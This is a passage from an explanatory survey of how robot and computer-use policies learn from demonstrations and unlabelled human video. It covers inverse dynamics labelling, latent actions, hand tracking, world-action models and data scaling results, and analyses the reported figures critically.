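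Some earlier VLAs generated actions as if they were words, one piece at a time. One of them, OpenVLA, did poorly when Black and colleagues trained it on their data and tested it on tasks such as folding shirts and bagging groceries. Even a version of π0 trained for no more steps than OpenVLA beat it on all five tasks. OpenVLA could not produce chunks of actions, which Black and colleagues considered a major reason for the gap.

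The two phases of π0's training were also a way to deal with drift. Pretraining used more than 10,000 hours of robot data of mixed quality, in which robots often recovered from mistakes. Post-training used between 5 and more than 100 hours of cleaner demonstrations of the target task. Clean data alone would teach fluent movement but little about recovery, whereas the mixed data included some of the corrections that DAgger would have collected on purpose. Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task. When the task was putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly outperformed the alternatives with one hour of data, but with five hours some of them did about as well.

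### What the shared datasets taught

Ten thousand hours is more than most laboratories can record for themselves, so researchers have pooled their demonstrations. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, give the size of the main public collections:

| Dataset | Hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000–3,000 | 60 pooled datasets, 22 embodiments, 527 skills |
| DROID | 350 | 564 scenes, 84 tasks |
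| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 106 scenes, 217 tasks |

Open X-Embodiment made it practical to train one policy on recordings from many robots, but it also showed how poorly such recordings fit together. *GR00T N1* describes pooled robot data as "data islands" because the machines have different sensors, joints and control methods. Black and colleagues included Open X-Embodiment and DROID in π0's training, but open data made up only 9.1% of the mixture. Most of that open data came from robots that received just 2 to 10 commands a second, which is too slow for delicate work, but it was valuable for its range of objects and surroundings.

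DROID covers many scenes briefly, averaging about 37 minutes of recording per scene, while AgiBot World averages about 28 hours. DROID's variety made it slow to collect, and 50 people took a year to record 350 hours, or seven hours each. AgiBot World used 100 robots to record over a million demonstrations, which makes it a good source of repeated examples for a particular machine. Ma and colleagues used 100 demonstrations of each of 15 tasks from it for post-training.

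They also found that pretraining on more hours of pooled robot data stopped helping with unfamiliar tasks. They attribute this to how people collect the data, using scripted tasks in a limited number of places. Sending the robots to more places would help, but each robot needs a trained operator, a control rig and regular repairs.

### Recording actions without a robot

People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), or UMI, describes one with a camera attached. A person does the task with the gripper, and software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensor. That path and the opening and closing of the fingers provide the action labels, and a robot with a similar gripper can try to follow the same motion. All the information fits in one ordinary video file, and the person needs no experience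 with robots. Policies trained this way washed a dish, folded a sweater with two arms and tossed objects into the right places.

The device records where the gripper went but not how a robot's arm could get it there. A person can reach round a shelf in ways the robot's joints don't allow. The basic design also doesn't record most of what the person feels. *RUMI* (2026), a version with haptic feedback, cites several successors that add force or touch sensors, and others that replace the gripper with a device worn on the whole hand.

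Generalist has used wearable devices, known as data hands, on a far larger scale. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist called this robot data in the announcement, but said in April 2026 that the model's pretraining had used recordings of people wearing the devices and no robot data.

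With so much data, Generalist could measure how performance changed with the amount. It pretrained models on different portions of the dataset, post-trained each on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured *validation loss*, the error in predicting actions from recordings held out of training. The loss followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. A power law means that each doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same percentage. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut the loss by about 7%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. Such a formula lets a company estimate whether another year of recording is worth the cost.

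The law held only for large enough models. Those with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pretraining, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The content of the recordings also mattered. When Generalist compared eight pretraining mixtures, combining two collections from one supplier gave a higher prediction error than using either alone.

Validation loss can't show whether a policy will drift, because it measures errors only in situations that the demonstrator reached. Generalist therefore also compared models in blind A/B tests on real robots. More pretraining raised the average success rate even when post-training used only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, required the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data.

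GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed much less. Generalist pretrained it on more than 500,000 hours and then used about one hour of robot data for each task. It published these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The averages are 19%, 64% and 99%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining on human recordings helps, because the models in both columns used the same GEN-0 design. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had not only more data but also better training methods, new ways of generating actions and reinforcement learning from its own practice.

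That practice probably explains its speed. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and π0, and Generalist says the model can work faster than its demonstrations. Copying alone does not train a policy to do this. The company chose the tasks, and it says that others it tried did not reach 99%.

### Copying a surgical procedure

Surgery is well suited to collecting demonstrations because many surgeons already operate by teleoperation. In *SRT-H* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to control the da Vinci, a surgical robot used in hospitals around the world. They trained it for the part of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery connected to the gallbladder. This takes 17 steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and no recovery were possible, the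 whole sequence would succeed only about 60% of the time.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the system splits the work between two transformers. Every three seconds, the upper one receives the last five images from the *endoscope*, the camera inside the body, and issues a short written instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder". It also determines whether the robot needs to correct something first and, if so, sends a correction such as "move right arm to the right" instead. The lower transformer combines this instruction with the endoscope and wrist-camera images to produce roughly the next two seconds of movement as a chunk of actions.

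*SRT-H* (2025) used about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 gallbladders taken from dead pigs, divided into some 16,000 short labelled sequences. The demonstrator also deliberately made mistakes, such as missing a grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover. The researchers used a form of DAgger to fine-tune the upper transformer on verbal corrections as well. Both methods gave the policy examples that a smooth operation would never have included.

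The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before. People loaded new clips and changed its tools, as a surgical nurse normally would, but did not otherwise intervene. It missed some grasps and overshot some targets, then corrected itself. The upper transformer chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70%. Since it looked again every three seconds, it presumably had more chances when a correction didn't work. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

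Eight attempts is a small sample, and a robot that failed almost a third of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. The tissue was outside the body, so the robot didn't have to handle breathing or real bleeding, although it coped with red dye that imitated blood. *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (Krywko, 2025) reports that the person the robot copied was a trained research assistant. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a delicate procedure from demonstrations, but it doesn't test whether a robot can acquire an experienced surgeon's judgement.

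Closing a wound was harder to automate. *SutureBot* (2025) released 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through tissue and tying a knot, and noted that no physical robot had yet completed all three steps autonomously. ACS's *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (July 2026) reported that humanoid robots had operated on live pigs under human control.

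Hospitals could in principle supply far better demonstrations, since surgeons use more than 10,000 da Vinci robots. Kim told Krywko that Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer, is willing to release video of operations but not the record of how the robots' arms moved, apparently because it fears that competitors could reverse-engineer the machine. Without that record, the video has no action labels. Kim proposes attaching motion sensors to ordinary surgical tools to record surgeons' hand movements directly.

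## How can a model learn to act from video that records no motor commands?

Ordinary video has no action labels, and surgical video without a record of the robot's arm movements is one example of this problem. When OpenAI introduced a model that learned from gaming videos, it pointed out that language models avoid the problem because the next word in a text is both what the model must predict and what it must produce.

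Video of people also shows a different body from the robot's. The robotics site Rocking Robots points out that such video doesn't directly capture force or touch either, so a hand holding an egg gently can look the same as one about to crack it.

Researchers have found several ways to train models on video that lacks motor commands. All of these methods still need some recordings with action labels, and none measures the forces missing from the video.

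### Guessing which keys someone pressed

In a video game, the missing commands are fairly easy to guess. If a door swings open, the player probably clicked on it. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action taken at a given moment from the images before and after it. A team can train one on a small amount of video labelled with actions, then use it to label the rest.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used this method to train a model to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, then trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings held out of training, the labeller got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and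 cut this to 70,000 by filtering out other game modes and footage overlaid with logos or the player's face. The labeller added actions to these videos, and the team trained a policy on them by behaviour cloning.

The labeller has an easier job than the policy. If a video has frames o₁ to o_T, the labeller estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T),

while the policy estimates

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ).

To predict the player's action at moment t, the labeller can use video of what the player did next, whereas the policy only has access to video up to t and has to infer what the player wants to do. In a direct comparison, the labeller needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a behaviour-cloning policy to predict actions equally well.

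The policy learned to chop down trees, cut the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a good player about 1,000 consecutive actions. But it made only 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training on recordings of people building houses, it made 213 times as many tables and began to make stone tools.

Training on video first also made reinforcement learning practical. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack commands in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in a billion billion (2⁶⁰) attempts. An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from a policy trained on video made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal.

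When Baker and colleagues trained labellers on smaller sets of recordings, the resulting policies improved little with more than about 100 hours of labelled data. They estimated that the necessary contractor data would cost around $2,000. Users could not ask the finished model to do a particular task, because it had learned only to continue as a typical player would.

The same method suits other tasks done with a mouse and keyboard. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained a labeller on more than 600,000 automatically labelled steps from real websites, each consisting of two consecutive screens and the action between them. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. Pretraining an agent on these steps raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. Computer agents have improved much since then, so the size of the increase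 is more informative than the final score.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a far larger project, FDM-1. The company trained its labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. After training on less than an hour of driving data, the resulting policy could steer a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. It learned to do this more easily than a version without the video pretraining.

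The method breaks down when an action leaves no visible trace. Copying text, for example, usually changes nothing on the screen, and only a later paste shows that it happened. FDM-1's labeller therefore uses the whole recording, first filling in the actions it is most confident about and then using them to help identify the others. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an open labeller, takes only ten screenshots covering about two seconds and labels only the actions that those images imply. Labelling errors also carry over to the policy. Standard Intelligence found that machine-labelled video was better than contractor data for teaching mouse control but worse for teaching typing, and it attributes the typing result to noise in the labels.

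Induction Labs trained its Photon-1 model on about 18 years of raw screen video without a labeller, according to Distractify's *With Photon-1, David Li Is Testing Whether AI Can Learn by Watching*. A model trained this way can learn how screens change, but nothing in the video links a change to a particular key. To operate a computer, it still needs some examples that link keys to the changes they cause.

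### Letting the model invent its own labels

A video of someone's hands contains no robot commands. One solution is to have a model learn a short code, called a *latent action*, for whatever changed between two frames, and connect the codes to real commands later.

An encoder E looks at a frame and a later one and produces a code z. A decoder G then tries to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code:

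z = E(oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)

oₜ₊ₖ ≈ G(oₜ, z).

Training reduces the reconstruction error. The code has to be small, or the encoder could copy the later image into it. A code made of eight choices from 256 options each, for example, holds only 64 bits, so it has to leave out nearly everything the decoder can already get from the first frame. Ideally, it records something like "the hand moved left and closed".

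LAPA, a method published in 2025, uses such codes to train robot policies. The policy first learns to predict the code from the current image and an instruction, which requires only video. It then trains on labelled robot data to turn what it has learned into motor commands.

A code can reduce the reconstruction error without describing the action. *SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that codes tended to cluster by scene, so a person and a robot picking up a cup in different rooms could get unrelated codes. A policy trained to predict the human's code would then learn little about how the robot should move.

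SALA uses language to bring the codes together. A vision-language model describes each short clip in a phrase such as "grasp the cup". If the description of a human clip resembles those of several robot clips, training moves its code towards theirs, especially those of the closest matches. SALA also trains the robot codes to reproduce the robot's recorded commands, which keeps them from moving towards the human ones. In simulation, this raised the median share of the codes' variation explained by the action from 41% to 67%, and cut the share explained by the scene from 14% to 4%. Without the language step, the policy's success rate in varied scenes fell from 48.6% to 36.8%.

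Jin and colleagues then tested the method on a real robot with two 22-joint hands, on tasks such as assembling gears and pouring. They kept the robot demonstrations fixed and varied how much video they added of people doing the same tasks. The robot succeeded in 43 of 80 attempts with a tenth of the human video and in 58 with all of it. A policy with the same design but no latent actions couldn't learn from the human video and succeeded in 22.

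Latent actions remove the need to label human video with movements, but SALA still used 888 hours of teleoperated robot data, plus two to nine hours for each task. It also needed written descriptions for about 983 hours of the human video. That is much more labelled data than the Minecraft work required, and latent actions are useful only to the extent that they can be connected to the robot's commands.

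### Measuring the hands

A more direct approach estimates how the person's hands moved and uses that motion as the action label. It works best with *egocentric video*, in which a head-worn camera films the wearer's hands at work. Zheng and colleagues used more than 20,000 hours of it in EgoScale.

The first difficulty is that the camera moves too. If someone wearing the camera leans back 10 centimetres while reaching forward 6 centimetres, the hand moves 16 centimetres away from the camera. EgoScale uses existing software to estimate the camera's pose (its position and orientation) in the room, T, and the wrist's pose relative to the camera, H. Multiplying the two gives the wrist's pose in the room, W = TH, which recovers the 6-centimetre reach.

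A pose in somebody's kitchen is still no use to a robot elsewhere. The system therefore describes each wrist pose in a chunk relative to the pose at the start:

ΔWᵗ = (W⁰)⁻¹Wᵗ.

Here W⁰ is the starting pose, Wᵗ is the pose at time t, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, which undoes the starting position and rotation. Changing the room's coordinates would multiply every pose by the same transformation R, but this cancels out:

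(RW⁰)⁻¹(RWᵗ) = (W⁰)⁻¹R⁻¹RWᵗ = (W⁰)⁻¹Wᵗ.

This leaves an instruction such as "move 6 centimetres forward from where you are and turn slightly", which a robot arm can follow from its own starting position.

Fingers need a different conversion because human and robot hands have different joints. The tracking software locates 21 points on the human hand, including the wrist. An optimisation procedure then searches for a set of angles for the robot hand's 22 joints that matches the human pose and stays within the robot's mechanical limits. This conversion from human to robot movement is called *retargeting*.

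Zheng and colleagues trained their policy in three stages:

1. They pretrained it on 20,854 hours of human video, with the estimated wrist and finger movements as action labels. A human has no robot joint readings, so the network received a placeholder instead.
2. They continued training on people and robots doing the same 344 kinds of tabletop task, filmed with matching cameras. This took about 50 hours of human data, recorded with motion-tracking gloves, and four hours of robot data.
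3. They post-trained it on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 of them.

The amount of robot data is small, and the pretraining improved results on real robots. But the accuracy of the labels depends on the hand tracking, which was noisy in video from ordinary homes and workplaces, so the researchers included 829 hours of more accurately tracked recordings from EgoDex. Even with perfect tracking, a movement that suits a human hand may not suit the robot's.

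Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAP*, argue that robots should not copy human movements exactly. Their system still tracks people's hands, but a simple program turns each second of movement into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm, close gripper", rounding distances to the nearest centimetre and angles to the nearest five degrees. During training, the image-and-text part of the policy learns to predict these phrases for both people and robots, along with a short explanation of why the movement makes sense. A separate part learns the precise movements and controls the robot without generating text.

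On five real tasks, the EgoLAP policy completed an average of 80.1% of each task, compared with about 35% for the best alternative way of encoding the movements. Although the phrases are too coarse to control a hand, they can help during training because they describe what human and robot movements have in common. The robot's own data supplies the details.

### Predicting the video and the actions together

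A *world-action model* (WAM) predicts what the camera will see next and the actions that will bring it about. Researchers usually build one from a video generator, which has already learned from web video how objects tend to move. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe a WAM called DreamZero and split its task into two factors:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video).

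The first factor predicts future images from earlier images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The second is inverse dynamics, which Baker and colleagues used to infer the actions behind a recorded video. DreamZero uses it to find the actions that would produce the video it has predicted.

A single network predicts both video and actions. It starts as a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trains on about 500 hours of teleoperated robot work at 22 sites, including homes, shops and offices. Training uses flow matching, as in π0, except that the network learns to remove noise from video and actions together, and the training error covers both. If a clip has no action labels, training can use the video part of the error alone. Human video can therefore improve the model's predictions of how a task should look, while the model learns from robot data which commands produce those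 images.

On the robot, DreamZero predicts 1.6 seconds of video and 48 actions at a time. Once the robot has acted, the system replaces the predicted images with what the cameras saw. This prevents mistakes in one prediction from feeding into the next, although the robot can still move into a situation that the model handles badly.

Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on ten tasks absent from its robot training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Its average progress score, which gives partial credit, was 39.5%, compared with 16.3% for the best vision-language-action model. The researchers also reported completion rates for a second robot, on which DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but finished only 22.5% of attempts.

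They then added 12 minutes of human video showing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, without action labels. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With so few trials, the standard errors were 7.6 and 10.4 percentage points. If the two measurements were independent, the 16-point gain would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the result is encouraging but tentative.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with errors in the predicted video, which the robot then followed. A smaller version with 5 billion parameters made more visual errors and averaged 21% on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the full model. DreamZero's memory also covers only about six seconds, and it performs poorly on tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* adds that models trained on ordinary video can misjudge depth, so the robot reaches too far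 or not far enough even when the predicted images look right.

Changes in appearance can also be a problem. Jin and colleagues tested four other WAMs in simulation. Two succeeded in 79% and 87% of attempts in plain scenes but in less than 4% when the scenes varied. The other two still succeeded in around 40% of attempts in the varied scenes, so not all WAMs share this weakness.

Predicting video is also slow. The first version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to plan each chunk. Ye and colleagues cut that to 0.15 seconds, but they needed two data-centre chips and a shortcut that made the actions somewhat less accurate. Newer models are smaller. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) has 7 billion parameters and runs up to 3.95 times as fast as the previous best open model on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark, while scoring higher. Runway's *Praxis-1* likewise uses the company's video pretraining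 to control robots. NVIDIA is building its next robot model, GR00T 2, on DreamZero research.

### Showing the robot one video

All these methods change the model's parameters, but Skild AI's S1, announced in August 2026, can attempt a new task after seeing a single video, with no further training. This is *in-context learning*, the same ability that lets a language model follow an example in its prompt.

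According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the company trained the model from the start to follow video demonstrations. In each training example, only a demonstration video specifies the task, and the video may show a different room, camera angle or body from the robot's. To predict the right actions, the policy must infer what the demonstrator was trying to do and how far the robot has got. This training may be why S1 benefits from a demonstration, while GPT-6 Astra did worse after Zhang and colleagues showed it one.

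In one trial, Skild's staff filmed a person potting a plant, and the robot began the job 11 minutes after they started recording. S1 also flipped a pancake. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company searched its training data afterwards and found no example of flipping anything (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

To measure the value of the video, Skild AI trained a second policy with the same data, computing power and basic design, but gave it written instructions instead. With 100,000 hours of training data, S1 completed 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the second policy. Physical skill explains only part of this gap, because a ten-minute video also shows the order of dozens of steps, which a short instruction may leave out. With only 1,000 hours of data, the policy with written instructions did better on familiar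 tasks, by 53% to 43%.

The 66% figure is the success rate for each step. If a task has five steps, each with an independent 66% chance of success, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

0.66⁵ ≈ 0.125,

or about one in eight. For ten steps, it is less than 2%. The real rate could be higher if S1 is good at some tasks and poor at others. With a 92% success rate per step on half the tasks and 40% on the rest, the average would still be 66%, but S1 would finish about a third of its five-step tasks.

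The real rate could also be lower, because people stepped in after each failure so the robot could attempt the remaining steps. The Rundown AI points out that the score therefore doesn't measure how often S1 finishes a whole job without help. Pathak told Wessling that S1 was not quite ready for people's homes.

Skild AI estimates that showing S1 one video helps about as much as post-training the other policy on 380 robot demonstrations. That policy still improves with more demonstrations, and it reached 86% with 2,000. At that rate per step, it would have about a 47% chance of finishing five independent steps. S1 works well when objects have been moved or replaced with similar ones, but it does much worse when the robot has to do half the actions with the opposite arm from the one in the video.

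S1 can be used on a new task without action labels, but creating it required them. Pathak says its pretraining combined human video with teleoperation, simulation and recordings from people wearing motion-capture gloves. Skild AI spends three dollars checking data for every dollar it spends collecting it.

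## Does pretraining on human video make robots more skilled?

In most of the large experiments so far, robots whose training began with human video did better than robots whose training did not. Some handled objects better, while others mainly coped better with visual changes, such as a different tablecloth. Researchers also measure improvement differently. Some count finished tasks, while others report only how closely a model predicts recorded movements, which is easier to measure but also easier to misinterpret.

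### Twenty thousand hours and five tasks

For EgoScale, Zheng and colleagues chose tasks that require skilled use of the fingers. Their robot had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a tight deck and file it by colour, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and use a syringe to move liquid between two tubes. Before each trial, the evaluator positioned the objects to match an overlaid image of the intended layout. This limited unexpected variation in the setup, so any gain from pretraining probably reflects better handling more than better tolerance of new surroundings.

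The researchers pretrained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then post-trained each one directly on robot demonstrations of the five tasks, skipping the middle stage in which people and robots do matching tasks. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, a gain of nearly 0.1 each time the hours doubled. The score can't keep rising at that rate for long, because three more doublings would bring it to the maximum of 1.

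The score includes partial credit, which is sometimes high. A robot that grasps the bottle and turns the cap through three continuous rotations gets 0.6, even if the cap never comes off.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted people's wrist and finger movements in 2,000 recordings held out of training. Models trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 hours improved at first, then levelled off or got worse as they began to memorise their data. The best error for each amount of data closely fitted the formula

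L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D,

where L is the mean squared error and D is the amount of human video. The paper gives D in hours, but that can't be right. For 20,000 hours, the formula would give

0.024 − 0.003 × 9.9 ≈ −0.006,

and a squared error can't be negative. Rounding of the two constants is not enough to account for this. If D is in *thousands* of hours, the formula gives 0.024 for 1,000 hours and 0.015 for 20,000, a believable drop of a little over a third.

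Even with this correction, the formula must eventually fail, because its predicted error reaches zero when ln D = 8, or about 3 million hours. (Because the constants are rounded, that point could be anywhere from about 0.8 million to 18 million hours.) No model could predict people's movements perfectly, since two people rarely pick up a cup in exactly the same way. The power law that Generalist fitted to its own recordings never predicts an error of exactly zero, but it doesn't account for this natural variation either.

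Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their data, but they report "no evidence of diminishing returns". This is true only if returns are measured per doubling of video. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowers L by about 0.002, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000, which takes ten times as much new video.

The paper also concludes that a model's error on human video predicts how well the robot will do. Error did fall as robot performance improved, but the comparison covers only five amounts of data, and anything else that improved with more video would have shown the same pattern. A better test would compare models trained on the same number of hours of video but with different errors.

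### Human video against robot recordings

A laboratory could also spend its money on more robot recordings. In HumanScale, Ma and colleagues pretrained one copy of a world-action model, which predicts both video and actions, on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They post-trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and measured how well each predicted the actions in other robot recordings:

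| Pretraining data (5,000 hours) | Error on the 15 post-training tasks | Error on 25 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| Robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

The two sources were about equally useful for tasks the model had practised. For unfamiliar tasks, the error was about 20% lower after training on human video.

Matching human video and robot data by hours favours the human video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots and spend less time idle. In the 100-hour datasets, the human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences and the robot data about 8,000. The comparison is fair for someone deciding how to use recording time, but it doesn't show that one human movement teaches a robot more than one robot movement.

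*HumanScale* also reports that pretraining on human video raised success rates on real robots by 52.5 percentage points with familiar objects (from 40% to 92.5%) and by 90 points with new ones (from 0% to 90%). These gains are over a model with no pretraining on human or robot movements. The abstract appears to present them as gains over pretraining on the same amount of robot data, but the experiment did not make that comparison, and Ma and colleagues report no success rates for the model pretrained on robot recordings.

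In *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team then compared success rates in simulation. They used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. They post-trained every model on 50 demonstrations of each task, all recorded in the same plain scene. They then tested it in that scene, in scenes with new backgrounds and table textures, and in scenes that also varied the lighting, clutter and table height.

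Pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video beat pretraining on as many hours of robot recordings by 7.3 percentage points in the plain scene, by 52.3% to 45.6% with new backgrounds, and by 27.6% to 22.4% when everything varied. Even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings in all three settings. With only 100 hours of each, robot recordings were slightly better in the altered scenes. This may be because showing the right kind of body matters more in a small dataset, and variety matters more in a large one.

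For each setting, the researchers reported the score of the model version that did best in the test. This inflates the scores somewhat, but it does so for both sources of data.

### Better handling or better tolerance of change?

Ma and colleagues also trained an improved version of the model on up to 50,000 hours of human video. In the plain scene, the video made almost no difference. The model succeeded in 87.9% of attempts without it, and in between 87.4% and 89.0% with it. The altered scenes gave a very different result:

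| Human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success when everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

With new backgrounds, the first 100 hours of video raised success by 20 percentage points, by far the largest gain per hour. Between 100 and 50,000 hours, each tenfold increase in video added about nine points. At that rate, reaching 100% would take about 50 million hours.

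The same team tested a real robot on stacking paper cups, folding a towel, putting things in a drawer and tidying a desk. Pretraining on human video raised average success from 57.5% to 87.5% when conditions matched the demonstrations. When the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, the policy pretrained on human video succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, compared with one of 40 for the policy without it. The policy without human video had not been pretrained on robot movements either, so pretraining on any large collection of recorded movements might have produced some of the improvement.

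Greater tolerance of change doesn't explain all the gains. In EgoScale the layout hardly changed, and the robot still got much better at using its fingers. The real robot in *Open-HumanWAM* also improved under familiar conditions. So did an earlier, weaker version of the simulated model, whose score in the plain scene rose from 69.5% to 80.0% with 10,000 hours of human video. Human video seems to improve the handling itself when the robot's own demonstrations leave plenty of room for improvement. Once those demonstrations are enough to master the task in one setting, human video mainly helps the robot do the task in other settings.

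Human video can also replace some of the robot demonstrations. In the plain scene, with ten demonstrations per task, Ma and colleagues' simulated robot succeeded in 34.5% of attempts without pretraining on human video and in 50.1% after pretraining on 5,000 hours of it. With new backgrounds, the robot did better with five demonstrations and 5,000 hours of human video than with 50 demonstrations and no human video.

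### Why some groups see little benefit

Ma and colleagues report that other groups have found limited or inconsistent gains from human video, and attribute this to differences in training methods. Several of their own experiments show how easily a poor choice of method can waste the video.

Labels for hand movements made the largest difference. The researchers pretrained two models on the same 1,000 hours of video. One learned only to predict upcoming images, while the other also learned to predict the person's hand movements in about half of the footage. After the same post-training, the image-only model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new backgrounds, and the model that also learned hand movements succeeded in 34.8%. Further pretraining on images alone hardly helped.

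Zheng and colleagues found that the labels also need enough detail. When they labelled the wrists but not the fingers, the robot did poorly on all five tasks. It often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

Labels from different datasets also have to mean the same thing. One dataset may measure height upwards from the camera and another downwards, so the same number describes opposite movements. When Ma and colleagues converted four datasets to common coordinates, the success rate with new backgrounds rose from 43.2% to 52.2%, with no additional video.

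Post-training can undo much of the benefit of good pretraining. Most human video comes from a single camera on the head, but many robots also have cameras on their wrists. Adding the wrist cameras during post-training lowered one model's success rate with new backgrounds from 46.1% to about 34%. Another design lost much less, especially after more training on video of people wearing wrist cameras.

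Ma and colleagues also tested whether variety matters separately from hours. One series of datasets covered more tasks and places as it grew, starting with 62 tasks in 100 hours. The other covered 2,288 tasks at every size. Both ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset, so success rose faster in the first series mostly because it started lower. The researchers take the faster rise as a reason to increase variety and hours together. A more useful lesson is that someone who has only 100 hours of video should spread them over as many tasks and places as possible.

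### A million hours

Dyna Robotics (2026) has taken human video much further with DYNA-2, a world-action model whose pretraining used more than a million hours of it and no robot data. The company trained versions on four amounts of video, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. It then post-trained each version on 14 tasks, using at most ten hours of robot data per task. Its main results were:

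| Hours of human video | Error on human video | Error on robot recordings | Average robot score | Turning a lockbox key | Unscrewing a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

The two error columns measure predictions made before any post-training on robot data, and the last three measure the robots' performance afterwards.

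Dyna's fitted law for the error on human video is

E = 0.0691 × D^−0.0184,

with D in hours. The exponent is tiny. A thousand times more video multiplies the error by

1,000^−0.0184 ≈ 0.88,

which is a reduction of only 12%. Halving the error would take more than 20 million billion times as much video. Yet the robots' average score more than doubled.

This is partly because error on human video doesn't reliably show what the model has learned about robots. On recordings of 39 robot tasks that weren't in its pretraining, the model's error fell by 35%. Precision can also improve without much change in the average error. The share of movement predictions on human video that fell within Dyna's strictest tolerance rose by about half, but stayed below 3%.

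Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because nobody can know from an image exactly how a person will move next. If this accounts for 0.050 of the error, the avoidable part fell from 0.012 to 0.004, a reduction of two-thirds. Dyna has not measured the unavoidable error, so 0.050 is only an illustration, but a small change in the total could mean a large change in the part the model can still reduce.

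Small improvements also compound over a long task. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 92.3% of the time, the robot will finish about 20% of its attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 96.9% brings this to 53%. Other tasks can't be done below a certain level of precision. For example, a key that is slightly out of line with the lock won't turn. This may be why the lockbox score stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90%.

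That jump also makes the last row of the table weaker evidence of a general trend. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox alone added more than six of the eight points that the average gained between 100,000 and 1 million hours. The other 13 tasks improved by only about two points on average, so the last 900,000 hours seem to have helped most of them very little.

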